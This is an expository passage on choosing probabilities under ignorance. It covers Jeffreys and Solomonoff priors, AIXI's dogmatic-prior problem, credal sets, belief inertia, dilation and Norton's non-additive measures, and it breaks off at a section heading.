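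### Benford's law and the wine

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, obtain almost the same number by a different method, which uses Benford's law. The law states that in many collections of numbers, small leading digits are more common than large ones. The leading digit is N with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/N), which is about 30% for 1 and 5% for 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881 because the first pages of logarithm books wore out fastest. Parker and Jeynes regard the law as a consequence of scale invariance and treat it as information that is always available.

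They multiply the ratio by three, so that it runs from 1 to 9, and assume an exponential distribution with density Ae^(−λx). They choose λ so that the densities at 1 and 9 are in the same proportion as Benford's probabilities for those digits, ln 2 to ln(10/9). This gives λ ≈ 0.235 and a probability of 0.816 that the original ratio is at most 2. They compare this with published answers of 0.764, 5/6 and 15/16. An agent in the mixture case would refuse to run the process at 0.764 or 0.816, be indifferent at 5/6 and go ahead at 15/16.

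Parker and Jeynes hold that their solution is the same for the inverse ratio, because the scaled inverse also runs from 1 to 9 and receives the same exponential distribution. But this is the mistake that produced the paradox, because the two distributions assign different probabilities to the same event. When the agent applies the formula to 1/x, the process is safe if the scaled value is at least 1.5, which has a probability of 0.869. The expected utility of running the process is then about +0.21, so the agent's decision changes. The medians also conflict, because both calculations give 1.114, but if the median of x is 1.114, the median of 1/x must be 0.898.

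The exponential form causes this, not Benford's law. A log-uniform distribution over a whole number of powers of ten gives exactly Benford's probabilities for the leading digits, and it stays log-uniform when the agent inverts the ratio.

### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Symmetry arguments need someone to identify the relevant changes. In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a formula that requires only a model of how the data depend on the unknown quantity θ. It uses the Fisher information,

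I(θ) = E[(d ln P(data | θ) / dθ)²],

which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with θ, and so how precisely the data can locate it. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ).

Suppose another agent describes the problem with a different quantity φ. By the chain rule, its derivative is the first agent's derivative multiplied by dθ/dφ, so

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

Any density also changes by this same factor, so the second agent gets the same distribution whether it applies the formula to φ or converts the first agent's prior. Jeffreys's rule gives this agreement for every smooth change of variable.

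For a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives values of θ near 0 and 1 more weight than an even distribution does. After ten heads in ten tosses, an agent that began with the Jeffreys prior assigns another head a probability of 10.5/11, or 0.955, compared with 11/12, or 0.917, for the agent that began with an even distribution.

The rule depends on the measurement, however, and the mixture case does not include one. If the agent plans to measure the mixture, its prior depends on the instrument:

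| Planned measurement | Jeffreys prior is even over | Probability of safety | Expected utility of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, with a fixed margin of error | x | 0.625 | −1.25 |
| x, with a fixed percentage error | ln x | 0.815 | −0.11 |
| Counting drops of each liquid in a random sample | arcsin √s, where s is the first liquid's share | 0.825 | −0.05 |
| 1/x, with a fixed margin of error | 1/x | 0.938 | +0.63 |

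If the agents have to decide before taking any reading, the one with the last instrument runs the process and the others refuse. The prior now depends on the experiment instead of the parameterization. This may be tolerable in scientific work, since a statistician normally knows how the data arise, but the mixing ratio of a tank does not depend on which gauge is attached to it.

José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979, and James Berger helped develop them. A reference prior maximizes the information the agent expects to gain about θ from many repetitions of the experiment, measured by how far the data move its beliefs. For one continuous quantity, this usually gives the Jeffreys prior. The two priors can differ when there are several unknown quantities, a case in which Jeffreys's formula can perform badly. The reference method ranks the quantities by how much the agent cares about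 each, so the prior may depend on which quantity matters most to the agent as well as on the experiment. Supporters do not claim that such rules can completely replace judgment. Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, points out that Berger calls subjective Bayesian analysis "indispensable".

### Conflicts with Bayesian updating

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1979 that rules of this sort clash with Bayesian updating. For example, a tank might have two gauges, one that measures x with a fixed margin of error and one that measures 1/x. If an agent updates on both readings, its final distribution depends on whether it started with the Jeffreys prior for the first gauge or the second. The order of the evidence doesn't matter under Bayes' rule, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. The agent could calculate a prior for both gauges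 together, which is a third distribution, but if it unexpectedly acquired the second gauge later, it would have to go back and change its prior.

Maximum entropy has a similar problem, which Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony identified in 1971. In the die problem, the principle gives three and four a combined probability of 1/3 before the agent hears the average. That probability falls to 0.280 if the reported average is 4.5, and it falls below 1/3 for every average except 3.5. But a Bayesian agent's present probability must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the report, weighted by how likely each report is. That weighted average can equal 1/3 only if the agent is certain in advance that the reported average will be 3.5, and it has no grounds for that certainty.

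Defenders can reply that the agent assigned probabilities only to the six outcomes, so Bayes' rule does not apply to the report. Maximum entropy then becomes a rule for starting again when a new kind of information arrives. This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the agent with no settled view of what it will believe after reports it can foresee, so it cannot use that view to decide whether a report is worth obtaining.

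Updating can also depend on the parameterization when the evidence has a prior probability of zero, as an exact value of a continuous quantity does. In *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) consider two independent standard normal quantities that turn out to be equal. If an agent records that their difference is 0, the probability density of their shared value is highest at 0. If it instead records that their ratio is 1, the density at 0 is zero.

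Trésor and Lukashchuk add a measure of distance between possibilities to the model and prove that, once this distance is fixed, maximum entropy gives at most one answer. They acknowledge that the agent still has to choose the distance. In a test where they knew the geometry of the measurement, ignoring that geometry could produce badly calibrated conclusions. They also compared several candidate distances using data on the ancient magnetism of rocks. Treating the choice of distance as an assumption that evidence can correct is more promising than trying to derive it from ignorance, but this only helps an agent that has evidence.

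Another response is to accept several answers. Jon Williamson does this, and he can hold that an agent should adopt one of the priors that the rules permit and reason from it as usual. Each agent then still reaches a definite decision, but in the mixture case, two agents with the same information could reasonably disagree about whether to run the process.

### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 does not require a choice of variable or experiment. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer could calculate and favours the ones with short descriptions. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, where a program is a string of zeros and ones. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities in hypothesis ν. Solomonoff's prior, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines it, is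 the mixture

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν,

in which the sum covers all the hypotheses. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight. One can get nearly the same prior by feeding the machine random bits and asking how likely its output is to begin with a given string, because a particular program of n bits then occurs with probability 2^(−n).

One advantage of this prior is that every computable hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so evidence can eventually support any of them, though the real world may not be among them. An agent also has to favor some hypotheses over others, since it cannot give the same positive probability to infinitely many of them. If a program without any randomness generates a sequence of zeros and ones, an agent using this prior is guaranteed to make at most a fixed multiple of as many wrong predictions as the length of the shortest such program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)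 describes the prior as mathematically motivated from first principles rather than arbitrary.

Simplicity also limits the effect of parameterization. A very short program converts x into 1/x, so switching between them changes the length of a description by only a few bits. The choice of machine has a similar but potentially much larger effect. A pattern that takes 20 bits to describe on one machine may take 200 on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference: for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

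|K_U(ν) − K_U′(ν)| ≤ c for every hypothesis ν.

This is because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs, and c need not exceed the length of the longer translator. Changing the machine therefore multiplies or divides each weight 2^(−K(ν)) by at most 2^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the factor is at most 4^c if the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The constant c depends on the machines but not on the hypothesis or the amount of data. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists therefore usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

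An agent with little data cannot ignore the constant. The choice of machine can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of up to 4^c, because one description may get longer while the other gets shorter. If c is 10, this is a factor of about a million. Each head doubles the odds that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, so it could take 20 heads in a row to cancel the effect of the choice of machine, or 200 if c is 100.

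In the mixture case the agent has no data, and a one-bit difference in description length can change its decision. The process is worth running if the odds that it is safe are better than 5 to 1. Suppose one machine gives odds of 4 to 1, so the agent doesn't run the process. If another machine shortens the descriptions of all the safe ratios by one bit relative to the unsafe ones, the odds double to 8 to 1 and the agent runs it. The invariance theorem allows this change and much larger ones.

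No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so any real agent has to approximate it, which makes the constant more important. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor that learns from data generated with one machine and is then used on problems weighted by another. Its guarantee keeps the same form, but the bound multiplies the approximation error by 4^c.

### An agent afraid to explore

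A bad choice of machine does more harm to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that starts with a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that such an agent can be stuck with a bad prior forever.

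Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, however poor. They add an environment that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, this environment gives it the minimum reward, 0, from then on, an outcome they call hell. They give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The result, which they call a dogmatic prior, is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

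While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them. Rewards are at most 1, so deviating has an expected reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than 0.01 if ε is 0.01. The agent will then follow the policy as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, if the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, a policy that gets only every third digit right earns an average of 1/3. The agent keeps following it, although guessing at random would earn an average of 1/2.

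Something similar could happen to an agent that faces the mixture case every day. If its prior gives enough weight to the hypothesis that running the process once will ruin the plant forever, it will refuse to run it each time. Refusing produces no evidence against the hypothesis, so the agent never learns that the process is safe.

A dogmatic machine can be fairly close to an ordinary one, at least in one direction. With ε at 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to describe the policy. Leike and Hutter show that the problem affects Bayesian agents generally, not just AIXI, when the environment reacts to their actions and the weights in the prior are unrestricted. They note exceptions, such as an agent that maximizes only its next reward in a prediction task, which no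 threat of later punishment can influence.

One solution is to exclude unnatural machines, but this requires a definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define it by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another option is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

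*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over machines, weighted by a further prior. If all universal machines are included, the priors this can produce are equivalent to those obtainable by choosing a single machine. This partly explains why the search for natural machines has been difficult, but it does not protect an agent from dogmatism, because the prior over machines could give nearly all its weight to a dogmatic one. The guarantee also concerns prediction rather than action, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may fail to converge to the best actions.

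AIXI is still optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the weights in AIXI's own prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior is optimal in this sense too, since obeying is best if disobedience probably leads to hell.

A different remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter discuss, does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible from its current position, whichever machine defines the prior. That best may still be poor, because the agent may already have entered a trap, a part of the environment with low rewards and no way out. BayesExp also has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the mixture case, it would sometimes test whether a process was safe by running it, even though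 it expected the process to be unsafe.

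## Sets of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley thought that scant evidence can justify a set of distributions without justifying any one member of it. They therefore objected to giving an ignorant agent a single distribution, as symmetry arguments and Solomonoff's prior do. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, every distribution in its set gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it knows nothing about the coin's bias, its set includes a distribution for every probability of heads from 0 to 1.

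Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the view with three urns, each holding a hundred marbles. The first has fifty black and fifty white marbles, the second has black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third has marbles of unknown colours. Joyce thinks that choosing any exact number for the second or third urn amounts to acting on evidence the agent does not have. The agent should instead keep all the distributions compatible with its evidence, and no others.

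An event whose chance is unknown can still have a single probability rather than a wide range. In Joyce's example, an agent draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. The agent has no idea of the coin's bias, but every distribution compatible with the evidence is symmetrical, so heads has a probability of exactly 1/2.

Defenders of maximum entropy reply that a probability of 1/2 already expresses suspended judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent with a set of distributions can decline both sides of a bet, while an agent with a single distribution always finds at least one side acceptable, because if one side has an expected value of e, the other has −e.

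### How a credal set works

Many philosophers describe a credal set as a committee in which each member has a complete probability distribution. The agent is more confident of one proposition than of another only if every member is. When evidence arrives, members that gave it a probability of 0 are removed, and the rest update by Bayes' rule.

In the mixture case, suppose the members' probabilities that the process is safe range from 0.7 to 0.9. Running it then has a lower expectation of 6 × 0.7 − 5 = −0.8 and an upper expectation of 0.4, so running it is better than not running it under some members and worse under others. The agent then dips in a test strip that passes 90% of safe mixtures and 30% of unsafe ones. If the mixture passes, every member's odds of safety triple. The probabilities then range from 0.875 to 0.964 and the expectations from 0.25 to 0.79, so running the process is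 better under every member.

Walley interpreted the lower expectation of an option as the highest price the agent would pay for it, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent would therefore pay nothing for a bet that pays 1 on blue, and would sell the bet only for 2/3 or more. At prices in between, it would neither buy nor sell.

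The set contains more information than the ranges. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every member of the set, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has an exact price. Ranges can also arise from exact probabilities. If an agent gives each of two tanks a 0.9 probability of being safe but doesn't know whether their faults are connected, the probability that both are safe can be anything from 0.8 to 0.9.

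A convex set cannot express an agreement that two events are independent if its members disagree about the events' probabilities. Suppose one member gives each event a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. A convex set must also contain their average, which gives each event a probability of 1/2 but gives both occurring together a probability of 5/18, more than the 1/4 that independence requires. Levi defended convexity nonetheless.

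### Changing the description

The vacuous credal set does not depend on the parameterization, because every distribution over the ratio x corresponds to exactly one distribution over 1/x, and vice versa. The same holds for the first liquid's share by volume or weight. The philosopher Jake Chandler used this to argue that only an imprecise agent can treat intervals of equal length alike for both a quantity and its inverse.

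The vacuous set also avoids the problem of how to divide up the possibilities. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) reports Walley's proof that it is the only coherent model that treats all outcomes alike and in which an event's probability does not depend on the list of possibilities it belongs to. For Keynes's unseen book, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1 whether the alternative is "not red" or a list of ten other colours.

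An agent might prefer a smaller set built from a few natural priors, such as even distributions over a quantity and its inverse. This rule gives a probability of safety from 5/8 to 15/16 when applied to x, but from 7/16 to 63/64 when applied to x². The agent can convert any particular set from one description to another, as it can a single prior, but the set that a rule selects may still depend on the description. Adding more priors widens the range. If the agent includes an even distribution over every power of x, positive and negative, the probability of safety takes every value between 0 and 1.

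### The edges of the set

The case for sets also applies to partial ignorance. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) considers someone who has thought hard about whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also restrain only the careful developers and give the others time to become more dangerous. The person cannot say that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, but does not consider the two equally likely either. DiGiovanni argues that any single probability would be arbitrary because the person has no good reason to weigh these considerations in one exact way.

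Suspended judgement differs from a probability of exactly 1/2, which any small piece of evidence would move above or below 1/2. Suppose that an open letter calling for a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and that two people give some weight to the signatories' opinion. The one whose probability was exactly 1/2 should now think that a pause is more likely than not to help. The one who has suspended judgement can raise every probability in the set slightly and still have some on both sides of 1/2.

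One could recover a single probability by taking a weighted average of the members of the set. DiGiovanni replies that our intuitions about the weights conflict just as our intuitions about the original question do. Equal weights do not help because, as with wine and water, they depend on how one describes the alternatives.

A more serious objection is that the edges of the set are arbitrary too. Someone who replaces 0.55 with a range from 0.4 to 0.7 has chosen two unjustified numbers instead of one. DiGiovanni accepts that a set with exact edges is an imperfect model of a vague belief, but holds that it is less arbitrary than a single number.

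This defends the set better as a description of belief than as a guide to action. In the mixture case, running the process is the better choice under every member of the set if the lowest probability of safety is 0.84, but only under some members if it is 0.82. An agent with no reason to prefer one of these lower bounds is in as bad a position as an agent that has to choose between 0.82 and 0.84 as its only probability.

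### Belief inertia

The vacuous set has no arbitrary edges, but an agent that starts with it may never learn. Let q be a member's prior for a hypothesis H, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the evidence E if H is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = p₁q / (p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)q).

If q is 0, the result is 0, and if q is 1, the result is 1. As long as p₁ and p₂ are both positive, the result changes continuously with q, so it takes every value in between. Members with every prior from 0 to 1 therefore become members with every posterior from 0 to 1. For any posterior r, one can find the prior that leads to it:

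q = p₂r / (p₁(1 − r) + p₂r).

This problem, called belief inertia, persists even if the mixture passes ten independent test strips. Each member's odds of safety rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but a member that started at odds of 1 to 59,049 only reaches even odds, and others started lower still. Excluding probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 does not help, because the set still contains members arbitrarily close to them.

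Excluding a wider margin does help in this example. If the priors run only from 0.01 to 0.99, the lowest probability of safety after ten passes is 0.998. Joyce mentioned a similar restriction for a coin of unknown bias, though he did not endorse it. Each member's initial probability of heads must lie within fixed limits, and no interval of possible biases may have a probability of 0, but Vallinder proved that this restriction is not enough.

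The proof uses beta distributions, a standard family of distributions over an unknown chance. A beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and is equivalent to the agent having already seen α heads and β tails. Its probability of heads is α/(α + β) at first, and (α + n)/(α + β + N) after n heads in N tosses. If α is 200,000 and β is 800,000, the initial probability is 0.2, and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses raise it only to 0.2003. Larger parameters would make the change even smaller. The set contains distributions with parameters this large and larger for every initial probability within the limits, so the range never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

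Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if neither α nor β can be more than m times the other, for some number m. But this restricts only the initial probability of heads. Both parameters can still be arbitrarily large, so the same proof applies.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996 Walley proposed a set in which α + β has a fixed value, s. He called it the imprecise Dirichlet model, after the distributions that extend the beta family to more than two outcomes. Each member has α = st and β = s(1 − t), where t is its initial probability of success and can be anything between 0 and 1. After n successes in N trials, a member's probability of another success is (n + st)/(N + s). The range across the set is therefore

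n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

Before any trials, the range is 0 to 1, as it is for the vacuous set. Suppose the ratio in the mixture case varies from batch to batch and nine of ten earlier batches were safe. With s = 2, the probability that the next batch is safe ranges from 9/12 = 0.75 to 11/12 ≈ 0.917. The expected utility of running the process is then between −0.5 and 0.5.

| s | Range after 9 safe batches in 10 | Range after 90 in 100 | Unbroken run of safe batches needed before every member favours running |
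|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 to 0.909 | 0.891 to 0.901 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.750 to 0.917 | 0.882 to 0.902 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.450 to 0.950 | 0.818 to 0.909 | 51 |

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) interprets s as a number of additional, unseen observations. Counting them all as failures gives the lower end of the range, and counting them all as successes gives the upper end. The value of s is also the number of trials needed to halve the width of the range from its starting value of 1. As s approaches 0, a single success makes the agent certain that the next trial will succeed. As s grows without limit, the set approaches the vacuous set and the agent learns nothing.

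The model's probabilities, like those of the vacuous set, do not depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. In one of Walley's examples, someone draws six marbles from a bag: three blue, two green and one red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8, however many colours the agent has listed. An agent that starts with a single uniform distribution over the possible proportions gets 1/4 if it distinguishes only red from not red, and 2/17 if it lists eleven colours.

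The usual choice for s is 1 or 2. Bernard supports a value of at least 1 with an example of eight successes in ten trials and the hypothesis that the chance of success is at most 1/2. Standard significance tests give results between 11/1024 and 56/1024, depending on the convention and the rule for stopping data collection. With s = 1, the probability of the hypothesis has exactly this range. Agreement with other statistical methods is a sensible reason for choosing s, but an agent could not derive this reason from its ignorance.

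A fixed s also commits the agent to definite beliefs before it has any data. With s = 2, every member gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses of an unknown coin will match, although for a fair coin this probability is 1/2. An agent that claims to know nothing about the coin would therefore pay up to 2/3 for a bet that pays 1 if they match. This value of s can also be unsuitable in practice. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies how one cause can make several components fail together. With s = 2, the estimated probability of a kind of failure that had not yet occurred fell much too quickly towards zero.

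Errors of observation cause a deeper problem. Piatti and colleagues proved that if every possible reading has a positive probability whatever the truth is, the range in Walley's model stays at 0 to 1 however many readings are collected. Suppose an inspector checks each batch and mistakenly passes one in a million unsafe batches. If inspections were perfect, a single pass would rule out the hypothesis that no batch is ever safe. With the small error rate, however many passes are recorded, the set contains a prior that gives this hypothesis a probability so close to 1 that inspection errors remain the most probable explanation. With a single prior, allowing for such a rare error would make almost no difference.

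Piatti and colleagues recommend starting with stronger beliefs, even if those beliefs are then no longer symmetric or depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Limiting t to values between 0.01 and 0.99 would let the agent learn from the inspector, but the agent would again have to choose the edges of its set.

### How far inertia spreads

Joyce accepted that an agent with no information about a coin's bias cannot learn it from tosses, because he thought learning requires earlier opinions about what the data would indicate, and such an agent has none. Walley was also untroubled by this, since he regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state that warrants a trivial model. For practical work, he recommended nearly vacuous sets.

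Vallinder argues that Joyce cannot confine the problem to strange coins. If the set must include every distribution compatible with the evidence, the same rule applies before the agent has any evidence. Even if those distributions must respect known chances, so that the probability of rain is 0.3 given that its chance is 0.3, they can assign any probability to the chance being 0.3. The probability of rain can therefore still be anything from 0 to 1.

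Other sources of knowledge lead to the same difficulty. The agent can infer from a coin's symmetry that the chance of heads is 1/2 only if it knows that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference, and it starts with a range from 0 to 1 for that claim too. It could defer to an expert, but first it would have to learn who is an expert. Vallinder concludes that the agent would have a range from 0 to 1 for every proposition that its evidence does not logically prove or refute, so it could not even become confident that the next raven it sees will be black.

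The philosopher Susanna Rinard answers that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. This prevents inertia if the remaining sets also exclude distributions that hardly respond to evidence. Vallinder would ask what justifies these exclusions, since they may also go beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's objection to single priors.

Another proposal changes the updating rule to remove members that gave the evidence a very low probability. In the mixture case, suppose the agent removes every member that gave ten passes a probability below 1%. The lowest remaining prior probability of safety is about 0.029, and the passes raise it to above 0.999. Vallinder objects that the order of the evidence can then affect the result and that the set may end up empty. Both problems arise easily with the test strips. If the agent updates after each strip instead, every member gives each pass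 a probability of at least 30%, so none is removed and inertia returns. If it updates on 44 passes at once, even a member that assigns safety a probability of 1 gives them a probability below 1%, so no members remain.

A third option is to add information to the set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin gave each member a weight for how well the evidence supports it. The philosopher Richard Bradley suggested ranking an agent's probability judgements by how confident it is in them. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the set's probabilities for heads might still range from 0 to 1, but the agent would be more confident that the probability is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. Vallinder considers these ideas promising but unfinished.

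The remaining option is to accept that the choice of set is partly subjective. A moderately wide set then goes less far beyond the evidence than a single prior does. This position is reasonable, and belief inertia does not refute it. But someone who holds it can no longer object to a single prior merely because the evidence does not determine it.

### White's painted coin

An agent with a credal set can also become less certain when it learns something. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, the agent knows nothing about a proposition X. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that the agent cannot tell which side is heads, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The agent then sees the coin land with "X" facing up.

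Before the toss, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2. "X" is on the heads side if X is true and on the tails side if X is false, so after the coin lands with "X" up, a member's probability of heads equals its probability for X. The members' probabilities for X run from 0 to 1, so their probabilities of heads now do too. If the coin had landed with "not X" up, each member's probability of heads would have been one minus its probability for X, and the range would still have been 0 to 1. Dilation is this widening of the range whichever way an observation turns out.

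White thinks dilation shows that credal sets are a mistake, for two reasons. First, seeing "X" seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads, since the agent knows nothing about X. Second, the agent knows in advance that its range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever it sees. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires an agent's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs it expects to have later, so the agent should apparently have that range already, even though it knows the coin is fair and would be ignoring that knowledge.

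The first complaint is the weaker one. An agent with a single distribution that gives X a probability of 0.9 also raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 when it sees "X". The observation is irrelevant only if the probability of X is exactly 1/2, and an agent that knows nothing about X has no reason to assign that probability. Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler also try to answer the worry about irrelevant evidence. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum think the example seems odd because people have poor intuitions about learning that two propositions are either both true or both false, even when the probabilities are exact.

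Joyce replies to the second complaint that the two future states differ even though their ranges are the same. A distribution in the set that gives X a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads if "X" is up and to 0.1 if "not X" is up. The average of these is 1/2, as the reflection principle requires, and the same is true of every other distribution in the set. The agent knows what its range will be but not which set of distributions it will have.

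This reply weakens the original argument for sets. Joyce wanted to distinguish probabilities based on a lot of evidence from those based on little. In White's example, the agent has more evidence after the toss than before it, but its range is wider, so the width of a range does not measure how much evidence the agent has. Dilation also affects behaviour. Before the toss, the agent would pay up to 1/2 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, but afterwards it would pay nothing, so it might prefer not to look at the coin.

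In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern argue that giving up credal sets would not remove the problem. In their version, one coin is fair, and the other has a black side, a grey side and an unknown bias. After both are tossed, the agent is told either that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the other landed black, or that it landed heads if and only if the other landed grey. Eva and Stern describe the agent's opinions without probabilities, using only judgements that one proposition is at least as plausible as another. The agent considers heads and tails equally plausible and does not compare black with grey.

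Suppose the agent learns that heads goes with black, and still considers heads and tails equally plausible. Then, before learning this, it must have considered "heads and black" as plausible as "tails and grey". Adding "heads and grey" to both makes heads as plausible as grey, and adding "tails and black" to both makes black as plausible as tails. Since heads and tails are equally plausible, black and grey must be too, which contradicts the agent's refusal to compare them. The agent must therefore lose its opinion about the fair coin, and the same happens if it learns that heads goes with grey. Eva and Stern show that a similar problem arises even without adding a possibility to both sides.

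They see three possible responses, each with a drawback. The agent could ignore the known chance of the fair coin, treat black and grey as equally plausible, or keep an opinion that it knows it will lose. They do not choose among these, but they note that the third is less drastic than it sounds. Ignoring a judgement that one will make later seems plainly irrational, but here the agent will have no later judgement to follow. On the other hand, it will have lost its opinion by learning more, and learning more is normally a good reason to defer to a later view. Replacing probabilities with another measure of belief does not avoid the choice if the measure still allows an agent to suspend judgement and to update its comparisons in the usual way.

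## Measures of ignorance that are not probabilities

Every member of a credal set is an ordinary probability distribution. Some theorists instead give the agent a single measure of belief that breaks the laws of probability. They usually drop additivity, the law that if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

### Norton's argument against additivity

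In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) treats the paradoxes of wine and water and of the unseen book as objections to additivity, whereas most writers treat them as objections to the principle of indifference. He starts from two principles that he considers close to platitudes, because both follow from the idea that a difference in belief needs a reason. The principle of indifference, stated without probabilities, is that an agent with no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes should believe each to the same degree. The principle of the invariance of ignorance is that an ignorant agent should have the same beliefs under two descriptions of the same possibilities if the descriptions differ only by an exchange of labels and a second exchange restores the original.

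The agent's knowledge of the ratio in the mixture case has this symmetry, because exchanging the names of the two liquids turns x into 1/x and leaves the range at 1/3 to 3. An even distribution over x breaks the symmetry, so the two principles conflict if beliefs are probabilities. The log-uniform prior has the symmetry, but so do infinitely many others, because the symmetry only requires every range of ratios to be as likely as the range of their inverses. A ratio above 2 must therefore be as likely as one below 1/2, but the probability of safety can still be anything from 1/2 to 1.

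With more symmetries, there may be no distribution that satisfies them all. Suppose an agent knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x by 1 − x keeps the range the same, and so does replacing it by 1 − √(2x − x²). Doing either replacement twice restores x. By the first symmetry, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.5. By the second, it is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. The probability that x lies between 0.134 and 0.5 must therefore be 0, and Norton shows that the same reasoning gives every other interval probability 0 too.

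He then asks which degrees of belief satisfy the principles if they need not be probabilities. In an example from Keynes, an agent knows only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. By indifference, each country gets the same degree of belief, I. If the agent instead lists the possibilities as France and the British Isles and is still indifferent, those two also get the same degree. France already has degree I, so the British Isles has it too. Other groupings extend this to every contingent proposition about the man's country, meaning every one that the agent's knowledge neither guarantees nor excludes. These degrees cannot be probabilities, because additivity would give the British Isles 2I, which equals I only if I is 0, and the probabilities of the three countries must add up to 1.

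One objection is that indifference might apply to only one of the lists, since one has three items and the other two. Norton finds it far-fetched that one list would be privileged, and adds that an agent could be too ignorant to know which one it was. He also gives a second derivation that does not compare lists of different lengths.

### A claim and its denial

In Norton's parable, an agent expects a coded message about two possibilities, "land" and "sea". Code book A has a number for each of the 16 logical combinations of the two. In code book B, each number means the denial of what it means in A, so 6 means "sea" in A and "not sea" in B. The agent assigns a degree of belief to each numbered message using book A, then learns that the sender is using book B. If the agent is completely ignorant, this should not change its degree of belief in message 6. "Sea" and "not sea" must therefore have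 the same degree of belief, and so must every other contingent claim and its denial.

Norton needs one more assumption, that no proposition is less credible than another that implies it. "Sea but not land" implies "sea", and "not sea" implies "land or not sea". This gives

sea but not land ≤ sea = not sea ≤ land or not sea.

The first and last propositions are also a claim and its denial, so they have equal values, and therefore all four do. Similar chains connect the other contingent propositions, so every contingent proposition has the same value, I.

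Giving a claim and its denial the same degree seems right for "sea" and "not sea" but is harder to accept for compound claims. A bet on "land or sea" wins whenever a bet on "land and sea" does, and in other cases too, so at the same price an agent should choose the first. Norton's state gives both propositions the value I, so the agent would have to base this choice on logic rather than on its degrees of belief. In the mixture case, "x is at most 1" and "x is at most 2.9" also have the same value.

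Norton acknowledges that his ignorance state resists Bayesian updating, though he thinks it is useful for reasoning about indeterministic physical systems. The state also gives the agent in the mixture case no expected utility, because the ignorance value *I* need not be a number.

### Benétreau-Dupin's reply

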